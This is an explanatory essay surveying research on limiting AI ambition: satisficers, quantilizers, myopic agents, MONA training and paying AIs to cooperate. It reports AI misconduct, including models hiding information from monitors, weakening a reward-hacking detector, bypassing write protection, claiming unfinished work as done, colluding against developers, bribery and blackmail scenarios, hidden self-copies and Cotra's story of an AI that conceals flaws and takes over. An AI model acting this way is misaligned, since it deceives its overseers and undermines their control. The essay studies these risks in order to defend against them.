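A built-in dislike of effort has a different weakness, because an AI may be able to get a lot done with little effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a smarter and better-resourced agent gets more done with the same effort, and describe a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant and never have to work again. The red car example shows how an AI could do the same. After one clean check, all the trusting AI's remaining checks together are worth at most 0.0005 ×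 0.90 = 0.00045, which is too little to justify many checks with an effort penalty of 0.001 each. But if building a tireless checker carried a single penalty of 0.0004, the AI would build it, and would incur no penalty for the resources the checker used afterwards.

The commenter who suggested a penalty for using resources anticipated this and said that the penalty should also apply to any agents the AI creates. Mathematically, that closes the loophole. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce such a restraint in a very capable AI. They expect a "surface patch" that would wear off as the AI reflected on itself and changed, and they add that companies have little reason to try, because persistent agents are more profitable. This is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, and they offer no experimental evidence for it. Still, the servant example shows that a restraint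 would have to cover more than the AI's own effort.

An AI that wanted other things would have a reason to stop checking, even if its designers hadn't built one in. If it also wanted a blue boat, for example, it would stop inspecting the car once its time was better spent on the boat. People stop checking the front door for much the same reason. But this makes the second premise depend on other wants, which the third premise is meant to rule out. An AI that wants only a red car may lose nothing by checking and so have no reason to stop, while one with other wants strong enough to pull it away from the car will pursue those instead.

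## Designing an AI to stop at good enough

An ideal maximiser keeps checking the red car because another check, if it has no downside, is always slightly better than stopping. Designers could keep the goal but change the rule the AI uses to choose actions. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result reaches a set level. If the level is 0.95 and the AI is already 99% sure that the car is red, doing nothing is acceptable, so it can stop.

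*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) compares this agent with a maximiser whose utility function has an upper limit. In the example, both make paperclips. The satisficer values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so it meets its target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten (0.9 × 10 = 9). The bounded maximiser gains nothing from an eleventh paperclip, but at 90% it is still one expected paperclip short of its maximum, so it keeps counting the ones it has.

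When checking is free, staged success will calm a bounded maximiser only if it removes all doubt, whereas a satisficer needs only enough evidence to reach its level. The AI that thinks people stage one success report in five is 80% sure that the car is red, so with a level of 0.75 it would stop at once. With a level of 0.95, it would first run an independent check that catches 95% of failures. If the check found no failure, the AI would be about 98.8% sure and would stop there.

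A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that a satisficer can settle for a long shot. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips is worth ten on average, so it meets a target of nine, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with none. Treating paperclips beyond the ninth as worthless before taking the average would fix this, but it would also turn the agent back into a bounded maximiser, which keeps counting its paperclips.

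### Becoming a maximiser, or building one

Armstrong mainly argues that a satisficer that can rewrite its own code may not stay a satisficer. A maximiser with the same utility function would score at least as well on that function, because it makes the best available choice every time. So if any plan reaches the target, "turn into a maximiser and let it handle the problem" will usually reach it too. When the problem is complicated and the rewriting is easy, this is also the easiest plan. Armstrong concludes that unless designers find very good rules against this change, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers.

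In one case from the comments, rewriting is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, should she refuse, 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is good enough. Before the toss, her prospects are

- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

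Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser because only a maximiser reaches the target. She wouldn't have to if she chose a complete plan at the start instead of one move at a time, but the only acceptable plan would still be the one a maximiser follows.

Another commenter objects that the problem comes from Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. The agent has a maximiser's utility function and a separate stopping rule, so it ignores the rule when it can. If the utility function instead gave the same score to every expected total of 9 or more, the agent would gain nothing by changing. Armstrong answers that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function. They eventually agree that the dispute is about words, and that under either definition satisficers are, or quickly become, a kind of maximiser.

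The argument is weaker once the satisficer has reached its level, because it can then accept staying as it is. The danger comes earlier, while the car is still blue. Another commenter worries less about rewriting than about helpers. A satisficer might build a machine to gather resources, and the machine might carry on after the satisficer is content. If the AI had built a machine that kept buying paint, people who convinced the AI that the car was red would still have to deal with the machine.

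### Too many acceptable plans

Armstrong later thought the main problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. Booking the body shop gives the red-car AI a 97% chance of success, which is above its 95% threshold. But its rule also allows it to buy the body shop, turn into a maximiser, or write a very long novel before booking the shop. The rule doesn't require a satisficer to do the minimum necessary, though people imagine it will.

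An AI designed to stop at good enough still needs a way to choose among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it thinks of, its safety depends on which plans it thinks of first, which in a trained model probably depends on its training. If it takes the quickest plan, it becomes a maximiser of speed, as one participant in the 2011 discussion observes.

A target with an upper limit at least rules out the very best plans. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, from 2017, Armstrong considers an agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a range. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, but loses one at random and picks from the other two. It wants an average between 4 and 6. A maximiser would pick the 10 when it could and the 5 otherwise, for an average of about 8.3, which is too high. Picking at random gives an average of 5, and so does a circular set of preferences, in which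 the agent takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. No maximiser could have those preferences, so this agent has no general tendency to become one. A satisficer does have that tendency, because the best plan is always among those it accepts.

The result is narrow. Armstrong says in the comments that the design is highly unstable and will usually rewrite itself into something else, just not into a maximiser. The agent can also follow an extreme plan and then deliberately lower its chance of success to fit the target. For example, an AI that wants the chance of a red car to be between 90% and 95% could seize every body shop in town, make a red car certain, and then arrange a 7% chance that the car is resprayed blue.

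The range can give an agent a reason to avoid evidence, which people staging a success would like. Suppose an agent wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 40% and 60%, and a videotape would settle the matter. Armstrong notes that the agent should avoid watching the tape. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply here, because the agent values a middling expectation for its own sake. The 2011 discussion includes a more drastic example, in which a satisficer that must never let its expected utility fall below the level could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there. But an agent that manages its own evidence is hard to predict. If its confidence were 30%, it might get an unreliable witness to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, hoping that the report would move its confidence into the range.

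### Agents that aim for a target

Aspiration-based agents take a range or an exact value as their goal and also specify how to choose among the plans that meet it. Suppose a painting robot should produce five red cars a day on average, and its booth takes batches of three or six. It can run the large batch with probability 2/3 and the small one with probability 1/3:

1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 5

For a task with many steps, the agent works out the lowest and highest average result it could still get after each action. It picks one action for aiming at or below the target and one for aiming at or above it, chooses between them at random with odds that make the average match the target, and sets a new target for the next step. If its model of the world is correct and the target is feasible at the start, its average result over the whole task equals the target exactly. *Non-maximizing policies that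 fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers targets for several criteria at once.

A policy can meet a target on average and still risk an extreme outcome. In a town with 10,000 cars, the robot would also average five a day if it had a 1 in 2,000 chance each day of painting every car and otherwise did nothing. The advantage of the approach is that many policies can usually meet a target, while few can reach a maximum, so designers can add criteria for choosing among the policies that qualify. They might prefer policies whose results vary little or that change the surroundings least. How well this fills the gap in the satisficer's definition depends on the criteria. The approach also requires a decision procedure that people write and keep separate from anything the system learns, and today's language models don't work that way.

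### Choosing at random from what people would do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits an AI to actions drawn from a distribution its designers trust, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes the design.

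Suppose human painters would come up with 1,000 plans for making the car red, all equally likely. One plan, baking the paint on with the fire sprinklers switched off, gives the most durable finish, so the AI ranks it first. But it burns down the shop, causing $1 million in damage. The other plans do no damage.

| Who chooses | Chance of the fire | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A human painter | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
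| A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 (top 100 plans) | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 (top 10 plans) | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| A maximiser | Certain | $1,000,000 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of plans makes each of those plans at most ten times as likely as it was among the painters. If harm can't be negative, expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*, where *q* is the fraction of plans it picks from. This limit holds even if the AI's goals are badly misaligned, and it doesn't depend on convincing the AI of anything.

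Quantilizing also offers an answer to the problem of helpers. Although becoming a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, it generally isn't a good way to quantilize. If only one human plan in a million involves building a tireless machine to guard the car, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of building one. This protection weakens as people get used to handing jobs to AI agents, because it depends on what people normally do.

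*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. The limit also weakens when the AI acts repeatedly, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in that setting. An AI that quantilizes ten actions in a row, each with *q* = 0.1, could be up to ten billion times as likely as a person to carry out a particular harmful sequence. The method also doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier theorems about power-seeking maximisers to other kinds of decision-maker, including quantilizers. This is compatible with Taylor's limit, which only compares the quantilizer with its starting distribution.

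Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot scored higher for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from human play, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey also proves that the guarantee for quantilizers fails when there is no limit on how much the score can underrate good behaviour, because discarding low-scoring actions may then discard the best ones.

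Developers already use a roughly similar method called best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and a scoring model picks the best. This makes any given answer at most *N* times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, so *N* corresponds to 1/*q*. Huang and Block (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-*N* leads to reward hacking when *N* is large, and propose a more pessimistic selection rule that doesn't get worse as *N* grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge answers by how often they win direct comparisons, and give a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking on that measure.

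Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general case for holding an AI near a safe baseline in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent maximising a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless designers give it an impractical amount of information about what they want. In their example, an AI running a power grid has to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds. They also prove that, with some objective and some strength of penalty, an agent penalised for departing from a harmless baseline will do better than the baseline, even with little information about what its designers want. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be in a particular case.

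*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that making an agent optimise less hard restricts all of its planning, including the useful parts, and that the added safety probably won't justify this loss.

### Would laziness last?

Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about laziness in a very capable AI rest partly on the argument about the lazy person and the hard-working servant, which is close to Armstrong's. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its laziness if there were a sufficiently lazy way to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish low effort from low ambition, since plenty of lazy people would ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria.

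The argument shows that a satisficer *may* build a maximiser. Whether it will depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which quantilizers and aspiration-based agents specify. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against designs like these by predicting that trained restraint would wear off, even if an international project penalised an AI on practice problems for doing too much or persisting too long. They reason that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder". They call this a recurring lesson of past research but point to no result that establishes it for trained systems.

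Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines a better-known argument for a similar conclusion: an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, sophisticated systems probably won't be so easy to exploit, and so they will probably be maximisers. A satisficer does look exploitable. If it is 99% sure of getting a red car and needs only 95%, a trader might persuade it to give up the difference. But it would stop trading at 95%, so its loss is limited. And even an AI that maximised expected utility could have a utility function that penalised upheaval.

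*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the opposite prediction, also about systems that don't exist. It argues that forcing a language model to maximise one measure would cut off lines of thought and make it less creative and less intelligent, even in pursuing that measure. An AI that set out to eliminate every obstacle would also face an absurdly long list of them, including hurricanes, rust and nesting birds.

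### Stopping too early and doing too much

Current models are lazy in some ways. Fortune (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and concluded that it had become "lazy", giving up on its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions over the best ones. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AIs stop work early and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

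A model that says it has finished when it hasn't may be satisfied with how its work looks, or may have run out of ideas, but neither is the contentment that pacification needs. The Claude Code episode does fit Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that companies won't want lazy AIs, since users complained and Anthropic treated the laziness as a fault.

The same generation of systems also does more than people ask. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of matched cases without that passage. The surrounding software mattered more than the model. One Claude model overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on which product ran it, and the lowest rates came from a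 product that asks before continuing.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had another AI continue real coding sessions, steering each towards a situation where the model being tested might overreach. Across 900 tests of three recent models, average overeagerness was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the most likely to start changing things when the user had only asked questions. It also kept bypassing a file's write protection after a written rule forbade this, while the other two models stopped entirely.

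So an instruction to stop can work very well on one model and badly on another. But neither experiment tested the argument about the servant, because neither gave a model, once it had done enough, an easy way to start a harder-working one.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested something closer to a satiable goal. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps while it drifted at random, and they lost points for going too far over the target. With one number, both models mostly succeeded and were able to do nothing when that was best. With two independent numbers, they often did well for a while and then drove one number up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini pushed a number with a target of 100 to more than 10,000, adding 325 in a single step at a penalty of over 100,000 points.

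The model was losing points by doing this, so seeking a higher score can't explain it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to copy its own recent actions and a default towards maximising. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so newer ones may well do better. But the failure appeared only when the models had a second target, and a trained AI that wants a red car will probably want other things too.

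## Limiting how far ahead an AI cares

A trained AI may have too many wants for anyone to satisfy, or even to list. Making it care only about the near future would limit all of them at once. An AI that cares about nothing after midnight has no reason to pursue a plan that only brings results next year, whatever those results are.

Myopia also makes an AI easier to pacify. A myopic AI loses interest in the car at midnight even if the car is still blue, so nobody has to convince it that it has succeeded. If people do fake a success, they only have to keep up the deception until midnight.

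### Discounting and cut-offs

Researchers usually model impatience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit once for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.9, a benefit one step away keeps 90% of its value and a benefit two steps away keeps 81%. After 20 steps the figure is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. With a hard cut-off, a benefit keeps its full value up to a certain step and has none afterwards. If the cut-off comes before the 20th step, the same benefit is worth nothing.

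An AI that discounts future utility will still protect distant benefits if doing so takes little effort, whereas an AI with a cut-off has no reason to protect benefits beyond it. Suppose an AI gets one unit of utility for every step the car is red. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of red steps is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units today, and the part from the 20th step onwards is worth about 1.2. A guard that cuts the risk of losing that later part by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.012 units. If building the guard uses up 0.01 units, the AI will build it. With a cut-off at the 20th step, the guard's later protection is worth nothing to the AI.

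An AI that gains nothing from a guard may still have no reason to avoid building one, though building it would usually take effort that the AI could use to achieve something before the cut-off.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a hard cut-off on how far ahead it cares, and a room designed to match that cut-off. The agent is a variant of AIXI and runs on a computer with no connection to the outside world. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if the operator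 doesn't.

The agent tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. It can gain power in the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. If the operator asks how to make a car red, the agent could try to talk them into buying it a paint factory, but by the time the operator bought one, the agent would already have received all the reward it cares about.

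The agent must be both myopic and confined to the room. A myopic agent with an internet connection might seize control of its reward before the episode ended, and a confined agent that cared about later episodes might persuade the operator to do things for it after leaving the room.

One loophole remains, because the agent has to learn how its world works and may learn something false. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and the agent might suppose that the stored number is what counts and that it could trick the operator into setting off events outside that lead someone to change it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this idea fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does.

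Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, a hypothesis that needs five more units starts out 100,000 times less likely. A hypothesis in which rewards depend on events outside the room has to model the outside world while the episode runs, which should take more memory than modelling the room alone.

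Their safety theorem concerns what happens as β approaches 0. The probability then approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a model in which nothing it causes outside can affect its current rewards. The theorem assumes that

- the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers,
- any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that would give the agent outside ambitions needs more memory than the truth, and
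- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The second assumption is the most open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues support it with the finding that, among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is only weak evidence that the assumption holds for an agent modelling the world.

The theorem also doesn't specify when the safe period begins. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. No computer could run the agent in any case.

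They also consider blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But people would build such an agent to get advice worth acting on, and this defence requires the operator to discard that advice.

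### Rewarding one step at a time

Most useful AIs can't work in a sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train AIs that act over many steps. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it:

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

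where γ is the discount factor. MONA sets γ to 0 and adds a second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Sanding a car earns a painting robot no immediate reward, but an overseer who knows about paint would approve of it. Tilting the inspection camera also earns no immediate reward, but ordinary training would still reinforce it if that let the robot score well on the next step by holding up a red card. MONA would reinforce the tilt only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, so the overseer doesn't have to work out why the robot tilted the camera.

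Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. A grader checked that each test was correct but not that the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made writing the program trivial. This model got a higher measured score than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

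In another experiment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone whether to approve it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it stressed how little money the applicant had left over. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not affect its performance.

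The remaining setting resembles the one with the painting robot. A simple agent on a grid with two boxes is meant to push one into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. The agent that optimised a single step didn't learn this trick, but agents that optimised over enough steps did.

The overseer has to base approval on their own judgement, without looking at the results. In one variant of the loan task, the researchers had another copy of the model, which they didn't train further, finish the job, and based approval on how well the copy's decision scored. The model being trained went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries.

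Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but none to influence later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

The method also reduces performance. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves baffled top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have trouble producing such a move. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

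Designers could compromise by optimising over a few steps, but a window that moves with the agent doesn't fully exclude later outcomes. Suppose a robot always looks two days ahead. On Monday it cares about Tuesday's results, which depend on what it will do on Tuesday, when it will care about Wednesday's. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than the effect of ordinary training.

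### Short-sighted training and short-sighted wants

MONA limits what training reinforces, which doesn't necessarily limit what the trained AI wants. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still carry out multi-step schemes, even though its training gave it no incentive to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an episode* explains how training on short episodes could give a model long-term goals. It defines an episode as the period whose results directly affect how training changes the model, so a goal about anything later is a beyond-episode goal. Suppose a company rewards a model today for actions that look likely to raise its profits in ten years. The model might learn to pursue today's reward. But if the company judges the actions well, the model that scores highest may be one whose goal is higher profits in ten years.

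MONA's overseer rewards steps that help later. Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning make beyond-episode goals more likely, just as long episodes do. So MONA might make the AI care about outcomes further ahead, even though it shortens the training horizon. MONA would still serve its purpose of reinforcing only plans that make sense to the overseer, but the AI would lack the indifference to the future that pacification needs. The MONA experiments measured what the models did, so they don't show how far ahead the models cared.

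In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones too. Another, who wants to use MONA, accepts that this might happen, which is all the evidence supports, but objects to concluding from this that the approach is doomed.

### Wants that reach past the episode

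An AI that wants a high score for its current episode would be conveniently short-sighted. But other motives would make a model do equally well in training, and some extend beyond the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses its title as a term for AIs that want to score well, to have training reinforce what they do, or to be the model that developers choose to use.

| What the AI wants | How far ahead it cares | Would it hide a fault that could come to light next month? |
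|---|---|---|
| A high return on its present action | As far as the rewards that training credits to that action | Only if the fault affects that return |
| A high reward for the current episode | To the end of the episode | Only if the fault affects that reward |
| High rewards in other episodes too | Possibly without limit | Yes, if discovery would lower later rewards |
| To be the model doing the work after release | Throughout its deployment | Yes, if discovery would cost it its place |

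When a model gets a single reward at the end of a task, as language models usually do, the first two motives lead to the same behaviour because every action gets credit for the same score. MONA gives each action its own approval score, which favours the first motive. Redwood Research thinks this motive might be safer, since an AI could hardly take over the world with one action.

"The current episode" may also be longer than it sounds. Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward. A model that does a job and then gets a separate reward for admitting its mistakes has gone through two episodes in one conversation. But if a company trained its AI on the outcome of a year-long project, the whole year could be one episode. And if the company corrected old rewards whenever it discovered a new fault, the episode would have no clear end.

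*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (Woodruff and Mallen, 2026) estimates how far ahead a reward-seeking AI of the near future would care. It gives a 55% chance that the AI wants reward only for the current episode, a 25% chance that it wants later rewards and hides this in training to protect its goal, and a 20% chance that it wants later rewards but doesn't hide it. Woodruff and Mallen suggest that a model may start out caring about all its copies because people refer to them by a single name. They expect training in which copies report on one another to work against this, since a copy that covered for another would lose reward.

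Meinke argues in an online comment that other kinds of training may widen a model's concern again. In this training, models split tasks among copies of themselves or resume a task from a summary of their earlier work, and they do better if they treat those other runs as part of themselves. Meinke thinks models currently get much more of this training than of the adversarial kind. Woodruff and Mallen cite weak evidence that a model can care about later episodes. Researchers asked a model that had learned to reward hack to write a prompt for a reward-hacking detector, and it deliberately wrote a weak one, although the detector would never judge the episode it was in.

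Even a weak long-term preference could matter a great deal in an otherwise myopic AI. Suppose an AI gives 99% of its weight to today's score and 1% to its influence in ten years. It would give up only about a hundredth of today's score to get all the influence it could want. But hiding a copy of itself on a spare server might not affect today's score at all, and then the 1% weight on influence would determine its choice. Redwood Research makes a similar argument about sabotaging the safety of future models, which an AI may be able to do with little risk to its present reward.

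Short-sighted wants also make an AI less useful. If it cares only about today's score, it has no reason to predict correctly whether a paint job will last ten years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* suggests asking the AI to predict what it will predict at the next stage, rewarding it for a match when that later prediction arrives, and using the real outcome only for the final stage. Each reward then comes soon enough for the AI to care about it.

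### Changes during deployment

An AI that starts out short-sighted may not stay that way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) speculates that an AI that wants only today's score would do little to preserve that want, because it loses nothing if it wants something else tomorrow. But an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to pass the goal on, and could do so through memory files, shared messages or code that other copies read.

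A long-term goal might have to arise only once to be a problem. If a company runs a million copies of an AI, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of picking up such a goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A test at the start of deployment would almost certainly miss it.

An AI that learned to seek reward may discover after deployment that nobody is scoring it any more. It could then behave as though it were still in training or fall back on its other wants. It could also reconsider what it wants, and Redwood Research thinks the result would be hard to predict. As a precedent for traits spreading between copies of an AI, Redwood cites a period when xAI's model Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

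Redwood Research recommends restricting how copies of the AI communicate and testing them throughout deployment. Developers could also keep training the AI while it works, which would limit how far its behaviour drifts. But if they rewarded it for the success of the whole deployment, it might come to treat the deployment as one very long episode.

### Rewards from a distance

An AI that cares about a single action can still respond to events years away if it wants a reward for that action and doesn't mind when the reward arrives. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote-influenceability* uses the term "remote-influenceability" for a reward-seeker's responsiveness to a distant party that can credibly advance its reward.

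Suppose an AI guards a company's paint store and expects a reward of 0.6 for reporting a theft. The thief promises it a reward of 1 for keeping quiet, and the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the thief will gain control of its rewards and keep the promise. Keeping quiet is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the AI keeps quiet. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the bribe still works after a one-year delay (0.63) but not after two years (0.57). If the AI gave no weight to rewards arriving after midnight tonight, a promise of a later reward would be worthless to it. To protect against such offers, the horizon therefore has to limit when rewards arrive as well as which actions they are for.

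The thief may not need to say anything. Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that an AI would work out that whoever ends up in power could easily reward the AIs that had helped. Mallen discusses this possibility in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026). One proposed defence is to train AIs to respond only to rewards from their developers. Without this training, if developers can satisfy an AI with small rewards, somebody else can bribe it with small rewards too.

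### Harm before the cut-off

An AI that reliably cares about nothing after midnight can still do harm before then. If it wants the car to be red until midnight, it might break into a paint shop at eleven o'clock, or use a paint that will eat through the bodywork by the weekend. Later damage and the threat of later punishment won't deter it, though they might deter a more patient AI. Redwood Research expects short-sighted reward-seekers to misbehave quite openly at first, because the current episode is their only chance and they don't mind being caught later. That would help developers notice the problem, though possibly only after the damage is done.

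The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 were recklessly trying to complete the tests they had been given, and they didn't need a long-term goal to behave this way.

How much harm an AI can do depends on how much work an episode contains. An AI that gets its reward after building one small piece of software has little opportunity to overpower anyone, while one that treats a year's work as a single episode has far more. Calendar time can understate how much an episode contains, because a thousand copies working for one day do more than two and a half years of work.

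MONA has the same limitation within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still cheat on the second step by writing code that lists the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage, which means using shorter steps for more capable AIs.

Redwood Research similarly suggests giving AIs smaller jobs. A company could ask many AIs to improve one part of the training process each, on a small budget and for separate rewards, instead of asking one AI to advance the whole field. The work would go more slowly, as it does in a bureaucracy. The AIs might still cooperate against the company, because whichever one gained control of the rewards could reward the others while giving up almost nothing itself.

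## Satisfying cheap wants for real

If a thief can win over an AI by promising it a small reward, the AI's developers can do the same, and they already control its rewards. Mallen's satiation proposal, published in March 2026, builds on this. Developers would give an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. Mallen would do this only if it didn't make the AI's aims more ambitious or its work much worse.

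Mallen illustrates the idea with a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about a powerful AI called Alex, which wants things like reward, approval and its own continued existence. Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work to get more of what it wants. The developers catch some of this and punish it with low rewards, which favours versions of Alex that are harder to catch. After enough rounds they see no misbehaviour, and eventually Alex takes over. In Mallen's version, the developers promise to satisfy Alex's cheap wants, so Alex tells them what these are. They find that Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. They then give it a reward of 1 after every task, plus a small bonus for good work.

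Satisfying Alex takes some computing, because it wants the developers to calculate how a reward of 1 would change the model, even if they never use the result. Doing this for everything a model writes would add about 70% to the cost of running it. An AI that wanted the changed version to do the company's most important work would be far more expensive to satisfy. Some other wants sound modest, but developers still couldn't grant them, such as a wish to switch off a monitoring system. Mallen admits that nobody should expect a preference as convenient as Alex's to arise naturally.

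### Finding the right payment

Developers need to find out how much is enough. Mallen suggests that they offer the AI a series of real choices:

1. They pick a typical task and a neutral outcome, such as no payment or the average reward from the last 10,000 steps of training.
2. They choose a satiation level, for example 0.99.
3. They offer the AI either a guaranteed payment, *S*, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. If it takes the gamble and loses, it gets the neutral outcome.
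4. They adjust *S* until the AI has no preference between the two.

The gamble represents a rebellion, which would also give the AI some chance of getting everything it wants and some chance of getting nothing. If the AI values scores in proportion to their size and the neutral outcome is a score of 0, *S* is 0.99. If the AI thinks a score of 0.8 is almost as good as a perfect one, a lower *S* is enough.

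The right payment may differ between chatting and coding, or between two coding tasks. Developers therefore repeat the experiment until they can predict *S* for a new task, and check their predictions occasionally. An AI might also prefer the gamble however high they set *S*. In that case they can pay it with a lottery, in which its chance of the full payment is

0.99 + 0.01 × its score on the task

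Half marks would give it a 99.5% chance, and getting caught would give it none.

All of this assumes that the developers can satisfy the want separately for each task, as they can with a score. Suppose the AI instead wants the developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently. They will either do this or not, so they can't honestly offer permanent storage as the prize in a hundred separate gambles. They would have to ask the AI what it would choose, which is weaker evidence than watching it choose.

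### When cooperation pays better than a takeover

Put the AI's favourite cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0. Because the AI is indifferent between *S* and the gamble, *S* is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

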